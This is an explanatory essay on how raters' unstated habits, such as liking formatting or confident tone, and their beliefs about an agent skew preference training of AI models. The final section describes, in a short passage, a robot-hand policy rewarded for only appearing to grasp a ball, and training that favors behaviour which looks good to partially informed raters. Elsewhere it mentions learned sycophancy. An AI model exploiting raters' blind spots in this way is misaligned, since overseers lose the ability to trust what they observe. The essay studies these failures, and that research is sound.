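# How Raters' Unstated Habits and Expectations Shape Preference-Trained AI Models

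## What is preference training, and where can a rater's habits enter it?

Preference training is a stage in making an AI language model. Raters, who are people hired or invited by the developer, compare two or more answers to the same request, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. Developers rely on this method because people can often tell a good answer from a bad one even when they can't write down a rule for the difference. But the preference label that stores a rater's choice records only which answer won, not why. If the rater favored tidy lists or had a fixed idea of how a machine should talk, the labels will reflect that, and a model trained on them can pick it up.

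The best-known case of a learner that learned to read its questioner instead of the subject is a horse named Hans. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, was showing the public that Hans could seemingly add, read, spell and name dates by tapping a hoof. A commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for tricks and found none. Stumpf's assistant, Oskar Pfungst, then found the cause. In *Clever Hans*, he describes a "procedure without knowledge", in which nobody present, including the questioner, knew the right answer. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated the problems knowing the total, he got 29 of 31. When asked about numerals printed on cards, Hans was right 8% of the time if nobody knew the answer and 98% of the time if the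 questioner knew it.

Tests with large blinders showed that Hans, the horse, relied on sight. He answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signs on purpose. When Hans was told to tap 13 but the questioner stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20 times. His answers followed the questioner's expectation even when it was wrong. When asked how many angles a hexagon has, he tapped 6, then 2, then 27, matching the number Pfungst had in mind each time.

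The comparison with language models is imperfect. Hans had to see a person while he answered, so blinders were enough to show that he relied on visual cues. A language model can answer without its raters present, because any influence they had came earlier, through their recorded choices, and is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### From a choice to a trained model

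Later work built on a method that OpenAI researchers Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They wanted to turn GPT-3, which merely continued whatever text it received, into a model that does what a user asks. They hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts (the text a user types), and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them.

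Those rankings trained a reward model, a second language model modified to give a single number for a whole answer instead of predicting the next word. In the last step, the first model, now called the policy, wrote answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. No contractor needs to read anything at this step, and the only judgments that shape the policy are the reward model's estimates of what a contractor would have chosen.

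To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Give answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training starts from the raters' choices and adjusts the reward model's scores to make those choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's probability, summed over all the labels. In the example, a label for A adds 0.31 to this sum and a label for B adds 1.31, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one.

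Now suppose that A and B are equally good and that A wins 73 times in 100 because raters like its layout. The fit again puts A one point ahead. The formula doesn't distinguish a point earned by accuracy from one earned by layout, so training will push the policy toward either.

Some information is lost before the model is fitted to the ratings. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose current version dates from November 2026, describes early projects in which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other. Training used only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly. The scale also had no midpoint, so a rater who saw no difference between two answers still had to choose one, and that label counted as much as one from a rater with a strong preference.

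The policy also needs a restraint. A reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones raters compared, and a policy free to pursue high scores will wander off towards texts that no rater ever saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ],

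where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, π_start(y | x) is the probability under the model as it stood before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses 0.23 points of reward. Besides keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate, the penalty keeps answers varied, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It offers no particular protection against raters' habits, though. A shift towards better reasoning and a shift towards more bullet points cost the same if they change the probabilities by the same amount, and how far a small bias can grow under those terms is a separate calculation.

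Rafailov and colleagues also introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and uses β times the logarithm of that same probability ratio as the answer's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on each label raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, so whatever swayed the rater affects the policy directly.

### What a rater can leave in the prompts, the answers and the labels

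Raters can influence the prompts and answers in a preference dataset as well as the labels. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) treats such a dataset as the product of three probability distributions: one over prompts, one over pairs of answers given the prompt, and one over labels given both.

Raters' habits can enter through the prompts, which raters often write. Ouyang and colleagues needed prompts from their contractors for the earliest models in the OpenAI project, because customers seldom sent instructions to a model that could not follow them. They asked the contractors to invent tasks and to write prompts for uses that applicants on the company's waiting list had described. A rater who invents a task decides what the model will practise on, and may also put an opinion into the prompt and then judge how well two answers deal with it. Lambert lists as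 an open question whether the author of a prompt should also judge the answers, since this could encourage sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Separating the two jobs is awkward because a conversation of several turns has to happen in real time. The conversation also usually continues from the answer the rater has just chosen, so each choice helps determine what the next prompt will be about.

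The answers matter because raters can only choose between them on features that differ. If both answers to every question take a secular view of the world, no number of labels will show whether raters prefer a secular view to a traditional one. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs the "measurable preferences" of a dataset, and the features that predict the winner its "expressed preferences". They compare two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose raters were all told to start conversations that touch on values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mainly in style, tone and whether the answer engages at all with a subject such as abortion. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, which was asked for four answers with "diverse values", and its pairs differ more in substance, for instance in whether they mention the environment.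 A rater with firm views on the environment would have had far less chance to act on them in PRISM, and the instruction to raters could not have made up for that.

Raters can influence the answers they compare, even though a model writes them. In the OpenAI project, the model that wrote most of these answers had already learned from answers that the contractors wrote. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a team can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy and using them to train a new reward model, and then a new policy. A habit that raters rewarded in one round is therefore likely to be more common in the answers they see in the next.

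Rater habits can also enter through the labels, which most of the research has examined. Movva and colleagues estimate how much a given feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two answers, refusing the user's request lowers that chance by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the company Anthropic, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points. Developers commonly pool such datasets, and a developer who pools these two trains on conflicting labels. The estimates are correlations, so they do not show that a voter chose an answer because it complied. This matters less for training than one might expect, because a model can learn a feature that merely accompanies winning answers as readily as one that made them win.

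In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note that an outside analyst of preference data typically has the prompt, the two answers and the winner, often a time stamp, and sometimes a code for the rater. The data usually don't include how long the rater had been working, what they had read in the previous hour, or whether they had taken a break.

### Error, disagreement, bias and hidden channels

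People who write about flawed preference data often use "noise" to mean several different things, so it helps to keep to one case. Suppose again that A and B are two equally good answers to the same prompt, and that many raters choose between them.

Random errors are slips, such as misreading a sentence or clicking on the wrong side. They affect A about as often as B, so with enough labels they cancel, leaving A and B with equal scores.

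Honest disagreement can produce the same totals. Suppose half the raters want a brief answer and always choose A, while the other half want a full one and always choose B. The reward model gives both answers the same score, even though no rater has made a mistake and each would choose the same way again. Collecting more labels does not resolve this split, which is hidden when each answer gets a single score.

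Systematic bias pushes many choices in one direction for a reason unrelated to the quality the developer wanted to measure. Here A wins 73% of the time on layout alone. The standard error of that figure is about 4 percentage points with 100 labels and under half a point with 10,000, so collecting more labels makes the figure more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that if mental strain shifts raters' judgments in a consistent direction, and strained raters are common enough, the average shifts too, even when no rater influences another. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it and report no new measurements. The statistical point holds for any bias that raters share, whatever its cause.

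A hidden channel is a route by which preference data carries information to the model that nobody meant to send. Whether a channel exists depends on what a learner can recover from the choices, not on whether the choices were good. Von Osten's head movements are the clearest example. They accurately signaled the right answer to his horse, so they were not a bias, but the horse's success depended on them. In preference data, a channel can come from bias or from honest disagreement. Suppose that the raters who like to write prompts about tax law also happen to dislike jokes, which may be perfectly reasonable. A model trained on their labels could learn that talk of tax calls for a serious tone, though no one set out to teach it that.

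Averaging ratings reduces random error, but it hides disagreement and does not correct a bias that most raters share, so these problems need different remedies. Asking new raters does not help much either if they share the bias. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models with contractors who had produced none of the training data, and these contractors preferred the new models to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. This is good evidence that the models had not merely fitted the tastes of particular individuals, but it does not show whether the two groups agreed because of shared good judgment or shared habits.

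An influence on a rater's choice is unstated when it appears in neither the instructions nor the rater's explanation. It is unconscious only if the rater is unaware of it, which requires separate evidence to establish. For example, a rater may know that they find long answers tiresome late in the day but never mention it because the form has no field for it. If a dataset contains no explanations, every influence missing from the instructions is unstated, and we can't tell from the labels alone which ones the raters knew about.

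Pfungst had evidence about whether the questioners knew they were giving signs. They denied it, and several still doubted the explanation after hearing it. Pfungst himself had made the movements for some time without noticing. Von Osten sincerely believed that Hans heard the questioner's inner speech, and his tests seemed to support this. With the horse's hearing supposedly blocked, 95% of the answers were wrong. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans answered correctly even when, on von Osten's theory, he could not have heard the question. So a person can offer an explanation in good faith and still leave the real influence unstated. Few studies of preference data examine awareness this closely, so "unstated" is the safer word for most of what they find.

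### Human preference data in 2026

Human comparisons no longer dominate this stage of training as they did in 2022. Lambert describes three main alternatives. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the policy's output, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution. In AI feedback, a language model produces the preference labels. With rubrics, a model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and an AI judge scores answers against the list. Price accounts for much of the shift. A human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent.

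People still supply labels where no program can check the answer and where the developer wants close control of the result. Some pipelines send the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model, and NVIDIA has mixed human labels with AI feedback to train its Nemotron models. According to Lambert, preference training is now largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. If so, human labels mainly shape the qualities on which a rater's unstated taste can have the most influence.

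Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI feedback is the reverse. Lambert also warns in the same book that sycophancy, wordiness and formatting habits pass from preference data into models, and these are biases in the ordinary sense. The rule is therefore more plausible as a claim that human data is less biased than AI feedback. A single judge model applies the same quirks to every pair it sees, whereas people in a crowd differ in at least some of theirs. An AI judge may also pass on human raters' habits if it was itself preference-trained on their labels.

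The amount of human data that goes into the leading models is not public. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outside researchers mostly have to measure raters' habits in public collections such as LMArena and PRISM, which may not resemble the data that large developers buy.

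## Do raters know why they choose what they choose?

Raters can almost always give a reason for preferring one answer to another, and some datasets store those reasons next to the labels. Psychologists have long asked whether the reasons people give after a choice match what actually swayed them. The answer depends a good deal on the kind of influence.

### What people can report about their own judgments

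Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, passers-by in a store compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none of the 52 participants mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected them, almost all denied it.

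In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs and later answered simple questions, such as naming a detergent. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to say Tide. Across eight such pairs, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying Tide was the best-known brand or their mother used it.

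People also confused cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warmly or coldly, with the same looks, mannerisms and accent in both versions. Those who saw the cold version found all three irritating and said this had made them like the teacher less. In fact, their dislike of the teacher had lowered their opinion of the accent.

Some participants reported influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some students' version included a passage about a baby's messy crib, and others' left it out. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it increased the impact. Students who had not read the passage predicted much the same effect when they saw it afterwards.

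Nisbett and Wilson inferred from this agreement that participants were judging what would plausibly cause such a reaction, as an outsider would, rather than remembering what had gone on in their minds. A stocking's knit is a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table. Such judgments are often right. The theory predicts that people will report accurately when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and inaccurately otherwise.

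The evidence has limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would sound foolish. Participants were also questioned after they had chosen, so the studies don't show what people might notice if they were coached or interrupted midway. Critics added that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly couldn't report, and that several related studies used unsuitable statistical tests. When the critics reanalyzed one of those studies, they found clear evidence that people had some access to what had influenced them.

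Newer experiments suggest that people understand their choices better than earlier research implied. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, recruited 300 people per study to make 100 choices between two options. In two of the studies, the options were homes to rent, which differed in nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. Participants then rated how much each attribute had counted, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights they estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies, and 0.57 in a study of movies. Decision scientists who read a description of the home studies expected a correlation of only 0.44.

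Part of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. The correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without these participants. Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, which is hard to explain if people merely apply common-sense theories to their own behavior.

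These results are compatible with the stockings experiment. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and later asked about each attribute by name. Each attribute was a sensible reason to rent a home or watch a movie. Their experiment did not test whether people would notice an influence that was not among these attributes, such as an option's position on the screen. It is not yet known whether people could learn to notice such influences. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) proposes training people to direct their attention inward and then checking whether they start to report influences they usually miss, such as liking something because it is familiar.

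This suggests that raters in preference training should be fairly good at saying how much they care about detail, brevity or politeness, especially if they are given a list of such qualities. They should be worse at naming influences that nobody would offer as a reason, such as which side of the screen an answer was on. When raters explain a choice in their own words, they may also borrow plausible reasons from the instructions.

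### Explanations for choices that raters did not make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested raters' explanations with a method psychologists had earlier used to study choices between faces. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the comparisons, they explained their choice in writing, with only one answer on the screen. In four cases per person, the page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Raters pointed out the switch in only 18 of 200 cases, or 9%.

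One rater chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the answer the rater had rejected, which called Lucifer himself a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

The 9% figure probably makes raters look more confused than they were. In 34.5% of the cases, the written reason fitted the answer the rater had really chosen, so some memory of the original choice had survived. In 35.5%, the reason was too vague to fit either answer ("Good response. I like it"). Only in the remaining 21%, where the reason fitted the substituted answer, was it clear that the reason could not have produced the rater's real choice. Some raters also noticed the switch without objecting to it, since nine who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

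Wu concludes that the way developers ask for preferences helps create the preferences they record. The experiment with human raters casts doubt only on the reasons raters give for their choices. A rater can write a fluent and specific reason that had nothing to do with the choice. The reasons raters wrote after an unnoticed switch were similar to genuine ones in length and timing, so neither can be used to tell them apart. The switch came after the rater had clicked, and ordinary rating involves no such switch, so the stored label would still reflect the rater's own choice.

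### What predicts a rating, whatever the rater says

Researchers can also study many judgments to find what predicts them, without asking raters to explain their choices. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of people to mark ten kinds of error in AI answers, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusals. A separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less.

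People may have given facts little weight because they cared little about accuracy, but they also had trouble judging it. As a check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same model had written for a different request. People marked more factual errors in these answers, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Like the students who disliked the cold teacher's accent, they seem to have let their overall impression affect how they judged a property that had not changed.

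Tone had a similar effect. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively, then themselves checked 300 answers for each kind of error. The participants found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The participants also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

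Hosking and colleagues varied the tone on purpose, so their result is better evidence of an influence than a correlation would be. It isn't perfect, since telling a model to sound cautious also changes what it says, and the researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall score. This is harder to interpret, since sounding confident may raise an answer's score, or good answers may come across as more confident.

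Nobody asked the participants whether tone had swayed them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form first impressions subconsciously, but their experiment shows only that the influence was unstated. Either way, it is a serious problem for developers, because a rater who sincerely tries to penalize factual errors can miss them in a confident answer and end up favoring it. The experiment used models from 2023, so the size of the effect may be different now.

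### Finding influences that nobody thought to look for

Hosking and colleagues had to choose in advance which properties of an answer to examine, whereas Movva and colleagues designed their method to find the properties automatically. An embedding model first converts each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The researchers then subtract one list from the other. The result captures how the answers differ, but a person can't interpret it because no single number stands for a recognizable property.

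They train a sparse autoencoder to make the difference readable. This is a small neural network that describes its input using a limited set of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the input from that description. The network has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to capture one recurring difference, such as the use of emojis. A positive value means answer A has more of the property, and a negative value means B does.

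A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what sets the answers apart. To check the description, another model uses it to mark which answer in each of 300 other pairs has more of the property. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these marks reliably track the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

None of this uses the raters' choices. The features found so far are the dataset's measurable preferences, the differences on which raters could have acted. To find the expressed preferences, the researchers take each feature in turn and fit

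P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βz + γℓ))),

where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers, and α, β and γ are numbers chosen to fit the raters' choices. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum in place of the difference in scores. The length term matters because some features, such as headings, are more common in long answers and would otherwise get credit for length. The researchers put z on a scale where one unit is a standard deviation, so if β is −0.37, an answer that had an even chance of winning drops to 41% when z rises by one unit.

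Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets, after removing questions with an objectively correct answer. They used all the features together to predict raters' choices, and the predictions scored 0.672 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A full reward model, which can use anything in the text, scored 0.766, so the features account for roughly two thirds of what the reward model gains over guessing. This share varies widely between datasets. The features score 0.700 against the reward model's 0.716 on LMArena, but only 0.587 against 0.789 on HH-RLHF, where most of what predicts a choice is not among the features.

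Formatting is among the strongest influences. On LMArena, Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text raises an answer's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points with length held constant. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers that chance by 48 points. Refusing lowers it by 31 points on LMArena, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowers it by 14 points, which could teach a model to sound confident when it shouldn't.

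### From a correlation to a cause

These figures are correlations, so they don't show why raters chose as they did. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasize environmental sustainability have a predicted win rate 34 points lower. Raters were probably rejecting irrelevant material, because when Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability generally had nothing to do with what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the raters place themselves at the political center or on the left. A reward model trained on the same labels could still learn to give answers about sustainability lower scores everywhere, even when a user wants to hear about it.

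To find out whether a feature affects raters' choices, researchers have to change that feature and keep the rest of the answer the same, as they have done with formatting. Movva and colleagues instead tested whether the choices linked to a feature affect a model trained on them. They used LMArena pairs in which one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied, and voters had overwhelmingly favored compliance. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest contrast between refusal and compliance, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%. Performance on the test's other questions did not change significantly.

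So a small set of labels can do a lot of damage, and the method can find those labels. The experiment doesn't show why people voted as they did. They may have wanted the harmful content or been testing the models, and either way they could have been fully aware of their reasons. The reversal also replaced the voters' judgment with the researchers'. Few people would object to that for harmful requests, but the same procedure would work just as well on a preference that reasonable people dispute.

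Other methods are simpler but less detailed. In Inverse Constitutional AI, developed by Findeis and colleagues, a language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. It then groups the proposals and tests which ones fit the data. Movva and colleagues compared the ten leading features from this method and their own on each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of raters' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles, such as creativity and clarity, and missed the preference for Markdown on LMArena. Movva and colleagues were evaluating their own method, which could bias the comparison, but they also report that each method found predictors the other missed and that Inverse Constitutional AI did better on one dataset.

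SEAL (Revel and colleagues, 2024) examines a later stage, when a reward model scores responses. It analyzes those scores using features named in advance, separating the values a developer wants from properties that should not affect the score. This can show what the reward model learned from its training data, but not what the raters had in mind.

### Do raters' explanations match the features?

Some raters in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred an answer. Movva and colleagues found their features without using these explanations, so they could check the features against them. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation matched any of the four features active for that pair. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when four randomly chosen inactive features were used instead.

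A rater's stated reason can match an active feature even if it had no effect on the choice, so 60.4% can't be read as the share of raters who knew why they chose. Matches are likely because raters usually explain a choice by describing the winning answer, and the active features describe how that answer differed from the other one. One rater wrote that a list made a planned bike route easier to follow, and the matching feature was the use of lists. That rater had certainly noticed the list and may well have chosen the answer for it, but the explanation would also have matched if something else had decided the choice and the list had merely been easy to mention. Inactive features also make an easy comparison, because the two answers hardly differ on them.

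The other 39.6% also doesn't measure how many raters were unaware, because explanations are often short and people leave out things they know. In one case without a match, the rater praised an answer as the best-structured outline for a plot, while the most active feature was about time management. The answer had divided a 20-minute story into timed scenes, so the rater's comment and the feature may have referred to much the same thing.

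The result does show that the features often match things raters themselves bring up, which makes it less likely that the features are artifacts of the method. To test awareness, researchers would have to change one property of an answer, confirm that the change alters people's choices, and then ask those same people whether it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson did roughly this with the word pairs, but the answers were hard to interpret. About a third of the students said, when asked directly, that the words had probably affected them, but for some words far more students claimed an influence than the words could have affected.

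### Letting people correct the inferred reasons

If people's own explanations are unreliable and statistical ones may be wrong, combining the two might help. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tried this with about 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and a similar number who chose between movies. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three guesses about their preferences, such as a liking for emotional depth, and could either remove the wrong ones or adjust how strongly each applied. The researchers then tested whether these corrections helped a model predict choices it had not been given.

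On moral dilemmas, raters evidently knew something about their own preferences that the model could not recover from 20 choices. Removing the model's wrong guesses about those preferences improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and adjusting the strength of its guesses improved it by 2.3. On movies, adjusting the strength added 2.6 points, but removing wrong guesses made no reliable difference.

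Participants still preferred the profiles that included their corrections in every version of the experiment. The preference was stronger for movies than for dilemmas, even in the group whose corrections had not improved the predictions. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not run this experiment on AI answers, where the differences may be harder to put into words. But a developer who asks raters to approve a list of their supposed reasons should expect them to endorse some that don't help predict their choices.

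## How do raters' expectations of a model change what they reward?

A rater's beliefs about the model that wrote two answers can affect which one they choose. Unlike a preference for lists or confident wording, these beliefs can't be found by searching the text of the answers.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that raters judge an action partly by what they think the agent (any system that acts in steps) can do next. In their example, a rater compares two clips of a self-driving car. The car takes a short road along a cliff in one clip and a longer road well away from the edge in the other, and both clips stop before it arrives. A rater who trusts the car will prefer the cliff road because it is quicker, while a rater who doubts the car will prefer the longer road, even if both want the same things from it.

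### Three models of what a rater compares

Researchers who study such clips usually keep the Bradley–Terry formula but disagree about the score that goes into it. The most common score is summed reward, the total reward the agent earns during the clip. It leaves out anything that might happen after the clip ends.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a score based on regret, or how far each action falls short of the best one available. The regret of taking action a in situation s is

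V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

where V*(s) is the future reward the agent can expect if it acts perfectly from s onward, and Q*(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a and then acts perfectly. Two clips can earn the same reward while one involves worse decisions. Summed reward then predicts an even split between them, and the regret model predicts that people will favor the better decisions. Regret fitted real people's choices better than summed reward did.

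But the regret model assumes that the rater imagines a perfect agent. Dandekar and colleagues replace it with whatever agent the rater actually has in mind. In their belief-based model, an action's score is

A(s, a) = Q_belief(s, a) − V_belief(s),

which is how much better the action is than what the imagined agent would do on average, if that agent takes over afterwards. The scores of all the actions in a clip add up to the total that goes into the Bradley–Terry formula.

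Training can change how well each of these models fits people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught raters to judge by summed reward or by regret, and the raters' choices moved close to the model they were taught. In a follow-up where people had to apply the lesson to a new task, the training failed for one of the models, perhaps because it tired them out.

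### A rater who trusts the agent too much

Dandekar and colleagues' smallest example is a choice between two paths. The safe path always gives 0 points. The risky path leads to a second decision, where the agent either wins or loses. The rater compares only the first step of each path. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and the rater expects the agent to win 90% of the time. The risky path then seems to the rater to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points.

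Neither first step earns any reward, so the summed-reward model predicts that the rater will choose the risky path 50% of the time. The regret model assumes the agent always wins, which puts the risky path 1 point ahead, so it predicts 73%. The belief-based model predicts 69%.

Now suppose the trained agent will actually win only 30% of the time. The risky path is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and a rater who knew this would choose it only 40% of the time. The overconfident rater's labels instead push the agent onto the risky path. Those labels cover only the first decision, so they can't correct the second. Conversely, if the agent would win 90% of the time, a rater who expects it to fail will steer it toward 0 points when it could have averaged 0.8.

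According to Dandekar and colleagues, raters should have in mind the best policy that training on those pairs could produce, which may be far from perfect if labels are scarce or the agent is clumsy. No rater could know this policy in advance, and Dandekar and colleagues use it only as a reference point for measuring how wrong a rater's belief is.

### How much a wrong belief can cost

Let δ be the size of the rater's error about the value of one action in one situation. Dandekar and colleagues prove that

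J_trained ≥ J_best − δ / (1 − γ),

where J is the average total reward a policy earns. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count: a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. An error of 1 point can therefore cost up to 10 points if γ is 0.9, and up to 100 if γ is 0.99.

If the error is small, the rater still prefers the right action, so the policy doesn't change. A larger error reverses the rater's choice and changes what the policy does in that one situation. The agent then loses at most δ each time it visits the situation, and its discounted visits add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), the total if it stayed there forever. The total loss is therefore at most δ/(1 − γ), and it is often much smaller. In the fork example, the belief was off by 1.2 points, but the agent lost only 0.4 because it passed the fork once.

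The result rests on several assumptions:

- The rater compares single steps and is wrong about only one action.
- The rater always picks the action with the higher score, so the choices contain no noise.
- The policy is tabular, meaning that it stores a separate decision for each situation.
- Training produces a policy that obeys every label.

The proof also assumes that the ideal belief matches what the trained policy actually earns. Dandekar and colleagues extend the bound to noisy choices and to several wrong beliefs, where the largest error replaces δ. They have no bound for policies that share parameters between situations, as every language model does. In such a policy, a bad label for one prompt can change the answers to other prompts.

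They also ran a simulation on a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs, varying how often the agent moved at random and how often a simulated rater assumed it did. When half of the moves were random, a rater who knew this produced a policy that averaged −7.36 points, compared with −8.45 for a rater who assumed none were. The largest loss came from underrating a capable agent. When no moves were random, the score was 7.92 with a rater who knew this and 1.71 with a rater who assumed 30% were random. But when 10% of moves were random, raters who assumed none were did better (3.11) than raters who assumed the correct rate (1.47).

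### Testing the idea on people

To find out whether real raters think this way, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare clips from a driving simulator and told them their choices would help improve a self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and safely overtake a slower vehicle, while another watched it drift across lanes and crash. Psychologists call this kind of preparation priming. A control group saw no video.

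Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair was faster and left less room for mistakes. In one pair, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other.

People who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we drew one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. The control group did not differ reliably from either of the other groups.

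The analysis covers only 138 people, 46 in each group. The researchers excluded participants who failed attention checks and then removed a few more at random to make the groups equal. They also counted only answers given with extreme confidence. Both the checks and the confidence ratings came after the videos. If a video affected who paid attention or how sure people felt, some of the difference could come from this selection.

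We also can't be certain that the videos worked by changing beliefs about the car. After the videos, participants wrote down which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated how safe each comment made the car sound. The ratings were lower in the group that saw the crash, so those participants probably did have a lower opinion of the car. But watching a crash may also make people more careful about driving in general, which would lead to the same choices. Showing some participants a crash by a different car would help separate these explanations. Participants gave a reason for each choice, but the statistical tests cover only the ratings, so we don't know whether people realized that the video had influenced them.

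### When the rater sees only part of what happened

A rater may also have to guess what the model has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The raters, watching on video, sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behavior.

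*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically. In its model, a rater uses whatever is visible to form a belief about what happened, then judges the run by its average reward under that belief. Training on these judgments favors the policy that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best policy.

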